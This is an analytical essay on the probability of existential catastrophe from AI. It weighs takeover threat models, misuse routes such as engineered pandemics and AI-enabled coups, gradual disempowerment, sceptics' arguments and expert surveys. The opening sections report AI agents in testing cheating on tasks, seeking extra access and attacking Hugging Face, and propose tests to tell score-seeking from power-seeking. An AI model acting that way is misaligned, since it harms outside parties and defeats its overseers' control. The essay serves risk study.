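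Perhaps the best reason for doubt is that pursuing a high test score is very different from seeking lasting power. An agent that pursues only its score has no reason to keep control of anything once the score is safe, and little reason to plan for years. This makes premise 5 less likely, but premise 4 doesn't depend on why a system seeks power. Christiano worries that agents trained to maximise reward might undermine human control to get it. A score-seeking agent could do enormous damage if the best way to secure its score was to take control of the computers that calculate it or the people who could change it.

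### How to tell the two explanations apart

These two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Situation | If the agent only wants the score | If the agent has a lasting aim of gaining power |
|---|---|---|
| The task has an honest solution within the agent's reach | It usually stays within bounds | It still looks for extra access |
| It could gain access that can't affect its score | It ignores the opportunity | It takes the opportunity if it expects to get away with it |
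| Its score is final | It makes no effort to keep what it gained | It tries to keep its access or pass it on |
| It moves to an unrelated task | Its aims change with the task | The same aims reappear |

The evidence so far fits the middle column better. Agents on the Hugging Face message board mostly discussed tasks no model had ever solved, and mostly sought access they hoped would help them cheat. AISI's runs in which a proper solution was available fit less well, although the agents still had a task to complete. The Hugging Face agents also passed tools and notes to others as their runs were ending. This could be a sign of an aim that outlasts a single run, or a habit from training, since OpenAI trains its models to collaborate.

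The clearest test would be to offer agents access that can't affect their score and that they understand is useless for the task. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigations into whether agents would have behaved worse under other conditions and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered neither question.

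Any such test must account for models recognising that they are being tested. An agent with a lasting aim would have a reason to ignore the bait if it suspected a trap, which would make it look like an agent that pursued only its score. Researchers could compare how a model behaves when it appears to believe the situation is real and when it appears to suspect a test. They could also retrain a model without rewarding its cheating, then try it on tasks unlike those in the training. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 would start to look too high if the power-seeking disappeared on those tasks too, and too low if it disappeared only where the model suspected a test.

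## Routes to catastrophe that need no power-seeking AI

Even if researchers found a reliable way to stop AI systems from seeking power, people could still use an obedient system to start a pandemic, a government could go to war on its bad advice, and a small group could use it to take power permanently. People could also slowly lose influence, without anyone intending harm, as companies and governments stopped needing them. A pandemic or a war threatens humanity's future mainly by killing people, so the size of the threat depends heavily on how hard it is to kill everyone. A permanent dictatorship or a slow loss of influence could threaten that future while leaving almost everyone alive.

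### Why it is hard to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the American research organisation RAND, examines whether AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the work, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it by working out how AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or the climate to cause extinction. They asked only whether such an attempt could succeed, and did not consider whether an AI system would ever make one.

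The table lists the obstacles Vermeer describes alongside the report's conclusions, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Scenario | Main obstacle | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads couldn't hit everyone, contaminate all farmland or produce as much ash as the impact that killed the dinosaurs | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
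| Engineered pandemic | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would have to reach them | Unable to say whether extinction is likely, or to rule it out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Someone would have to make huge quantities of very strong greenhouse gases without being caught | A true extinction threat, but with no clear role for AI |

Causing human extinction with a disease would be difficult, largely because there are so many people. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and one that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,300. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

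His team also concluded that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. An AI system would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and keep running after its human maintainers had died. A human attacker could supply the aim and do some of the physical work, which would make the early steps easier. But the last survivors would be just as hard to reach, and the attacker would have to avoid dying with everyone else.

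*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND used the wrong threshold, because conquerors rarely need to kill many people. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI system that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. This is a good reason not to treat RAND's results as reassurance about an AI takeover. The argument matters less for a pandemic or a war, which may leave no one in control to hunt down the survivors.

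Those survivors might still die out. The RAND team, quoted in The Sociable, warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, similarly says that extinction in general may seem unlikely, but nobody can rule it out.

### Engineered pandemics

Engineered pandemics dominate the discussion of deliberate misuse because a contagious disease can keep spreading, whereas a chemical weapon does most of its damage near where someone uses it. In this route, someone who wants to kill on a huge scale gets an AI model's help with scientific problems that would otherwise require an expert. They then produce and release a pathogen, which spreads faster than governments can respond.

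The result would be a global catastrophe. It would be existential only if the pandemic also reached people who had isolated themselves, or left the survivors permanently unable to rebuild. Isolation is the best reason to doubt this would happen, because communities would have strong reason to close themselves off once they saw what was happening elsewhere.

Many attempts would fail long before that. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told CNN in an interview carried by Scripps News that making a pathogen is like building with Lego without instructions. The order of the steps, the temperature and the environment all have to be right, he said, or "the whole thing collapses". If a design were enough, he added, developing drugs would be very easy. He also said that instructions for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but attacks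 are rare because governments control the supplies.

Xing is right that information alone isn't enough, but an AI model can also, for example, look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much this kind of help improves novices' performance. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 randomly selected participants could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

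Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily explain that difference. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

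The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into virologists. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, and participants found YouTube more helpful than any single model. But the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful benefit. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

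The results are also a weak guide to models available at the end of 2026. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the study ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has released Opus 5.5. If newer models make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, they remove one of the main obstacles participants faced. Users have also had more than a year of practice. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

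Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a lab or combine the tasks into one project, so a novice working alone in the real world would probably do worse than they did. The trial also doesn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who would do better than the participants did.

Even a modest benefit could matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a deliberate global pandemic over the next century would be 5% without AI, that AI multiplies it by 1.4, and that 1 in 100 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe. AI would then add two percentage points to the chance of a pandemic and 1 in 5,000 to existential risk, which is far above one in a million but below one in a thousand. If 1 in 10 such pandemics were existential, the added risk would be 1 in 500. The trial provides no evidence about how many pandemics would be existential, which depends on whether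 isolated communities would survive and recover.

Today's models might already help a skilled group cause a serious outbreak, although a trial with novices can't show whether they can. Killing everyone who survived the outbreak would probably require much more capable systems. If AI had to kill the survivors itself, it would need robots that could keep themselves and its computers running after the people who maintained them had died.

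### War

RAND's extinction report considers three ways in which AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could give AI models a role in launch decisions, and a model could give a frightened leader bad advice without having any aims of its own. False information, such as manipulated warning data, could convince leaders that they had to strike. An AI system could also gain unauthorised control of the weapons.

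Taking control of nuclear weapons without authorisation looks especially difficult. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told CNN that nuclear facilities aren't connected to the public internet. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive. This separation protects weapons from hackers, but a president could still act on a faulty analysis.

Another RAND paper, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), argues that wrong or very hawkish AI advice could make miscalculation more likely but is unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages attacks, and human oversight catches some mistakes. Human oversight seems the most likely of these restraints to weaken, because governments may delegate more decisions to AI or have less time to make them.

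For a nuclear war to become an existential catastrophe, the survivors would have to die out or never rebuild. Vermeer's team found that the existing nuclear arsenal could not cause extinction, whereas the CNN article describes nuclear weapons as "generally understood to be capable of killing off all human life". The team's finding is more convincing because the team compared the arsenal with what extinction would take. The finding might not hold for a much larger arsenal built in an AI-driven arms race, and it offers less evidence on whether survivors could rebuild civilisation.

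This route doesn't need more capable AI, because the weapons already exist and today's models can give bad advice to a government that relies on them. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who sits on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told CNN that AI amplifies some of the dangers but that the material risk still lies in the weapons themselves. If he is right, cutting arsenals, as Vermeer recommends, would reduce this risk however AI develops.

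### A permanent seizure of power

Dictators need many people to cooperate with them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. Those people can refuse orders, overthrow the government or stand aside while somebody else does. The threat of an uprising also discourages the worst abuses.

AI could remove these checks. A small group would gain control of systems able to do the work of soldiers, police and officials. It would then take power, perhaps from inside an elected government, and use AI surveillance to find opponents before they could organise. The systems would have to be obedient, so research that makes AI follow its operators' instructions more reliably could make this route easier unless someone also limits what operators can ask for.

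Many coups succeed, but an AI-enabled coup would be an existential catastrophe only if the resulting regime lasted forever. It would have to survive rebellions, foreign rivals, quarrels among its leaders and eventually their deaths. Foreign rivals are probably the best reason to expect it to fail. The Netherlands surrendered quickly in 1940, but the occupation lasted only five years because other countries kept fighting Germany. A permanent regime would have to control the whole world or be safe from everyone outside its borders, and its rivals would have AI too.

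That protection would be much weaker if one group got far ahead of everyone else. Many dictatorships have ended because their founders died, but AI might prevent this, since automated systems could go on enforcing the founders' wishes.

Today's AI can help a government watch its citizens, but it can't replace an army or a civil service. A permanent world dictatorship would therefore need much more capable systems, and probably large numbers of robots.

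### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues' main argument involves no coup. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions depend on them. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending, much of it from wages, is equivalent to about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights.

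If AI could do most work better and more cheaply than people, companies and governments would no longer depend on people. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. Workers would lose income, and with it their influence as consumers. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, much as some oil-rich states answer less to citizens whose taxes they don't need. AI systems would also produce more of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape what people want.

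Trying to solve one of these problems can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Early prosperity could also be misleading. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before AI can do every task.

Disempowerment could take a milder or a more extreme form. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from lost jobs to unmet basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts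 AI and ensuring that people's needs are met.

Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction. Relative disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe only if people lost every realistic way of regaining their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegating decisions to AI isn't enough for that, because people might keep the right to overrule the systems and the means to replace them.

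In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people organise and resist, often before what they expect has happened. Customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money, which can make it fail. Workers who expect AI to leave them powerless could likewise act while they can still vote and strike.

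The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do give reasons why resistance might fail. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and countries that limited AI could fall behind those that didn't. These reasons suggest that resistance would be difficult, but not that it would fail everywhere and for good. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene. Their proposals include requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue more heavily and measuring AI's share of GDP.

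They also quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control at 50%. That figure is hard to accept without a much stronger argument that people would miss or waste every opportunity to change course. But resistance wouldn't necessarily make the future safe. Jedlička thinks social conflict over the expected arrival of very powerful AI could be among the most consequential disruptions, even if the technology never arrives.

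Scribner reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Gradual disempowerment would need much more capable systems that could replace people in almost every important kind of work, but a long series of ordinary improvements could produce them. Resistance is most likely to succeed before then, while governments still need human taxpayers and soldiers. If a government automates its security forces first, people may not realize how much influence they have lost until strikes and protests have stopped working.

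## The case that the risk is negligible or cannot be estimated

Nobody has measured how likely any of these routes to catastrophe is. Some critics think the risk is negligible, and others think nobody can put a meaningful number on it. Apart from the objections to instrumental convergence and the physical obstacles to killing everyone, they mostly rely on four arguments: AI will spread slowly and stay under ordinary control, present methods won't produce systems dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, nobody can test the claim that AI poses an existential risk, and talk of extinction serves AI companies' interests or distracts from present harm.

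### Slow spread and ordinary control

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, so they aren't claiming that it's unimportant. Their case for expecting people to stay in control goes roughly like this:

1. AI affects the world when people deploy it, not when a lab develops it.
2. Several slow steps separate a new capability from its effects. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws have to adapt.
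3. Each step gives people a chance to limit what AI systems can do. Many of these limits lie outside the systems, which can't remove them by improving their own design.
4. People can therefore keep AI under control, as they have other powerful technologies, even if capability grows quickly.

In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of how slow adoption can be. OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from about 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Both examples predate the AI agents of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI systems without aligning them, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

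LeCun makes a similar argument, which *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs from a podcast interview. He expects defences to improve along with attacks. An AI system that tried to manipulate someone would have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would work like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

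The July attack on Hugging Face is a problem for the first premise because it happened during OpenAI's own testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could count internal testing as deployment, but then hardly any slow steps would remain between a new capability and its effects. However, Hugging Face shut the agents out without anyone having to correct their aims, and the argument relies on this kind of outside defence.

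In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepts that AI will change jobs slowly. He doesn't accept that its dangers are normal, because AI models develop abilities that even their developers don't foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor answer him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They concede that attackers can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. They instead base their case against catastrophic misuse on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

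Their main precedent is software that searches for security holes. It has outperformed unaided humans for years and anyone can download it, but it has helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. They don't expect a smooth transition to AI. They want governments to pay for better defences at schools, hospitals and power grids, but they call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. The argument therefore shows that people could keep the risk low, but not that it is low.

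Narayanan and Kapoor's most important concession is about AI that improves itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that their framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, and he gave self-improving AI as an example. He isn't very worried about it, because he and Kapoor think outside bottlenecks would remain. But they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself, which is what Hubinger and Christiano fear.

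*AI is not normal technology* adds that a technology can be discontinuous with earlier ones even if its effects are gradual at first. Slow spread also gives little reason to dismiss gradual disempowerment, which could take decades and would happen through the same ordinary adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

### Doubts about present methods

Another reason to call the risk negligible is that only a far more capable system could threaten humanity, and today's methods can't produce one. LeCun has long argued that language models lack a real understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and Marcus that they are unreliable on problems unlike their training data. If these are basic flaws in the design, more data and computing power won't fix them.

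Events in 2026 discredited some versions of this argument. One version held that a model trained on human writing could only recombine what people had already written, so it would never solve a hard open problem. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) describes OpenAI's announcement in September of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, which reportedly took as many as 10,000 agents. In October the company released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts. Klainerman is a mathematician who doubts that superintelligence is near, but he accepts that many of the results are correct. It is also hard to maintain that these systems can't plan, since hundreds of agents spent days coordinating an attack.

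The version of the argument that still stands is about inventing new ideas. Klainerman argues that present systems get better at objectives people give them, such as predicting the next word, whereas scientific revolutions change the framework in which people choose objectives. He asks what loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) would apply to discovering calculus or evolution.

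He also doubts that AI will soon improve itself without human help. AI systems can already improve some of the algorithms that developers use to train them. He compares this progress to the attempt to create life from simple chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can make some of the components, but reactions that succeed in isolation may fail when other compounds are present. In his view, improving parts of an AI system under human direction is likewise very different from self-sustaining improvement.

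The question about the loss function is a weaker objection than it looks, because natural selection had no loss function for calculus either, yet it produced people who discovered calculus. Klainerman can resist this reply because he questions whether physical processes fully explain the mind, but then his argument depends on a much more disputed claim. The point about self-improvement is stronger, since nobody has publicly demonstrated self-improvement that sustains itself. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 article that concludes from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

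Still, a system can be dangerous without being able to discover general relativity. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require that ability, and an even less capable system may be enough for someone who wants to misuse AI.

Even if present methods fall short, researchers may find better ones, and LeCun himself is working on alternatives. Suppose there is a 70% chance that present methods fall short, and in that case a 50% chance that researchers find better ones within the century. The probability that the necessary capability arrives would then be 65%. Someone who was previously certain that it would arrive would cut their estimate of the risk by about a third, for example from 5% to about 3%, which is still not negligible.

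Failed predictions give the sceptics some support. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, quoted in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, says that people around him have been calling AGI two years away since 2017. This is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but it matters less for a risk measured over a century, because a delay of ten or twenty years still leaves most of the century.

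### Whether anyone can test the claim

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute object that the extinction claim isn't scientific. The argument is that anyone making a scientific claim has to say what evidence would count against it, and that nobody can test a prediction of human extinction before it comes true. On this view, any probability given for extinction is just an opinion.

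Taken literally, this argument would also rule out estimating the risk from an unprecedented nuclear war. Nobody can test the whole prediction, but researchers can test many of its premises, such as whether training reinforces cheating or whether agents seek access that is useless for their task. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, suggest checking a risk estimate against the smaller, more common disasters that the same reasoning predicts. The events of July 2026 would count heavily against a model of AI risk that implied agents would almost never attack outsiders during tests.

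Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of the objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but argue that a government that restricts AI has to justify the restrictions to the people burdened by them. They think none of the usual ways of justifying a probability works for AI existential risk.

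Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents involving similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction through AI to support such an estimate. No asteroid has caused human extinction either, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

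The remaining option is to trust forecasters with good track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that a track record is very little evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two will differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. To be 95% confident of seeing that the first forecaster is better, it would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, a common scoring method, and around a trillion with the Brier score, another such method.

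This is a convincing argument against treating a forecaster's 2% as a measurement, but a much weaker one for acting as if the risk were negligible. A reader commenting below the essay points out that the uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase that risk.

They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, and favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. That is a reasonable political principle, but a legislator can use it only to decide who has to justify a pause, not to estimate how likely extinction is. The same reader asks whether policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

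### Hype and distraction

Some people suspect that the companies' warnings are marketing, or a way to get rules that keep out smaller competitors, and some of them conclude that the danger isn't real. Klainerman finds it paradoxical that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 extinction statement while pursuing the technology so aggressively.

The suspicions about motives may well be right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is no evidence either way. Someone who thought the risk was 2% before hearing it should still think it is 2%, not less. The suspicions also apply less to some witnesses, such as Coxon, who left Anthropic before his equity vested.

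The distraction argument holds that public attention and money are limited, and that talk of extinction leaves less of both for harms AI is already causing, so people should talk about extinction less. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how people assess risks in public, cites a *Nature* editorial from the same year headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes the same complaint and also calls for dismissing long-range forecasts that have low confidence scores.

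This is an argument about priorities. Someone who estimates the risk at 5% could think it gets too much attention, perhaps because nobody knows how to reduce it, while someone who estimates it at 0.01% could think it gets too little. It is also doubtful in some cases that attention to one problem comes at the expense of another. Better hospital cybersecurity, for instance, protects patients from criminals today and from more capable AI systems later.

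Koçak and colleagues provide some evidence that the two sides differ mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, rather than in their values. They used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI in interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how quickly capability will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. The podcast's guests may not represent everyone in the debate.

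### A low probability and an unknown one

The arguments about slow spread and current methods would show that the probability is low if they were sound. The argument about testability shows only that the probability is unknown, which doesn't justify treating the risk as negligible.

Even a strong argument that the risk is low could be wrong. Ord and colleagues show how to take this into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

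P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a million, the argument has a 95% chance of being sound, and the risk is 5% if it is unsound. The sound case then contributes 0.000095% to the total risk and the unsound case contributes 0.25%. The total is about 0.25%, which is 2,500 times the one-in-a-million estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

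Experts' safety arguments sometimes fail. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A particle collider in New York State ran for five years before anyone noticed a significant flaw in its safety report. After researchers corrected the flaw, the danger that the report had ruled out still looked extremely unlikely, but the error shows how hard it is to justify a tiny probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰, but it is hard to believe that any human argument is that reliable.

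The correction matters most for extreme estimates, and it can lower them as well as raise them. Suppose an argument implies a 95% chance of catastrophe. If the argument has an 80% chance of being sound, and the risk is 5% if it isn't, the total risk is 77%. The formula therefore applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence in catastrophe as well as to confident optimism.

The obvious objection is that the 5% has no basis. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate its own probability of being wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. Ord and colleagues largely agree, writing about the Large Hadron Collider that "we really have very little idea" what value to give P(X|not A). The table shows how much the estimated risk changes with that value when the argument's chance of being sound stays at 95%.

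| Risk if the argument is unsound | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% |
| 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% |
| One in a million | One in a million |

The objection is right that 0.25% isn't a measurement. P(X|not A) is roughly the risk you would estimate if you had never heard the argument. Someone who finds Carlsmith convincing might choose 5%, while someone who finds Thorstad convincing might choose far less, and the formula doesn't determine which value is right. But a critic who puts the total at one in a million needs P(X|not A) to be no higher than one in a million, which requires almost complete confidence that AI is safe even if the main reason for thinking so is wrong. Keeping the total below one in a thousand requires only a value below 2%, which is much easier to defend.

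Critics can also combine independent arguments, as physicists did in assessing the risk of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose the argument from slow spread and the argument from present methods each have an 80% chance of being sound, and either one, if sound, would make the risk tiny. If they are independent, there is a 4% chance that both are wrong, and a 5% risk in that case adds 0.2% to the total. They look fairly independent, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that progress will stall. But AI that improved itself without human help would refute Klainerman's argument and, by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, make theirs more likely to be wrong. If the two arguments always failed together, the chance that both are wrong would be 20%, and the added risk would be 1%.

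## What surveys and forecasters estimate

The critics' conclusions depend heavily on how likely a catastrophe would be if their main argument were wrong, and nobody can measure that. Carlsmith's six probabilities are one person's judgement. Several groups have instead asked large numbers of AI researchers and forecasters to estimate the total risk.

### The main estimates

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) describes the October 2023 round. Some researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others, chosen at random, estimated either the probability of that outcome resulting from humans' inability to control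 AI, or the probability of future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years. Almost all respondents also estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming that machines eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people.

The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. The quartiles were 1% and 25%, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

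The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in 2022 with experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests). Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another.

The highest estimates come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in AI safety and existential risk. In February 2026, 59 of them agreed to publish their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers may include risk from other causes.

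| Date | Who answered | Outcome | Period | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% | 95% interval for the median: 0.10–0.75% |
| 2022 | AI experts in the same tournament | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% | 95% interval for the median: 0.49–10% |
| 2022 | 15 experts on existential risk in general | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 4.75% | 95% interval for the median: 1.9–14% |
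| October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 5% | Middle 90% of answers: 0–70% |
| October 2023 | 661 AI researchers | Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 10% | 51% gave at least 10% |
| October 2023 | 655 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 41% gave at least 10% |
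| October 2023 | 2,704 AI researchers | "Extremely bad" outcome, if machines surpass people at every task | No limit | 5% | 38% gave at least 10% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 10% | Middle half of answers: 1–25% |
| February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | By 2100 | 25% | Middle half of answers: 14–50% |

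Every median is above one in a thousand, and all except the superforecasters' are above one in a hundred. Only one question covers exactly a century, and its median is 5%. The superforecasters' estimate is the least secure of these results because its interval extends down to one in a thousand. But they were also estimating a narrower outcome than most other groups. Someone who thinks permanent disempowerment is much more likely than extinction could agree with their estimate and still answer above 1% on the AI Impacts question.

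Some other published figures are about disasters that humanity could recover from. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, counts more than a million deaths as catastrophic. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, mentions a 2026 FRI question about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. To estimate existential risk from either figure, you would also need to know how often such disasters lead to extinction or become permanent.

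### How wording changes the answers

In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10%, twice the 5% median for the general question. The general median should have been at least as high, because a catastrophe that results from people failing to control AI is also one that AI causes. Naming a specific cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The effect is smaller than the medians suggest, though, since 51% of researchers answered at least 10% to the loss-of-control question and 47% did so for the general one.

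A different experiment changed the answers far more. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the tournament's researchers showed one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The group then gave its estimates in the form "1 in X" instead of as percentages, and its probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. An estimate of 5% reduced by a factor of a million would be 1 in 20 million, which is below all three marks.

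AI Impacts isn't very worried by this. It knows of no other study that has found the effect, and it points out that someone who believes the risk is one in a million but feels they should enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the social impact of very capable machines also give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't. These are good replies, but a percentage scale may push people towards large numbers just as mentioning lightning strikes pushes them towards small ones, so it isn't clear which format is closer to what people believe. The experiment is a strong reason not to take the difference between 1% and 5% very seriously.

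People can also misread a forecast. FRI asked a panel of AI experts what share of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI first presented this as the probability of that scenario, then corrected its report after a critic objected. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would call it rapid.

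### Who answers and who doesn't

People who choose to answer a question about extinction may be unusually worried about it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, compared with a mean of 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The Harvard question was slightly different, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and came more than two years later, but much of the gap probably reflects who goes to such an event.

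The summit's median of 25% has the same problem. People who think the risk is tiny rarely become leaders in AI safety, and those who do are unlikely to be invited to a summit on existential risk. The median therefore mostly reflects the views of people who are convinced the risk is serious. They may still be right, since some of them presumably entered the field because they studied the arguments and found them convincing.

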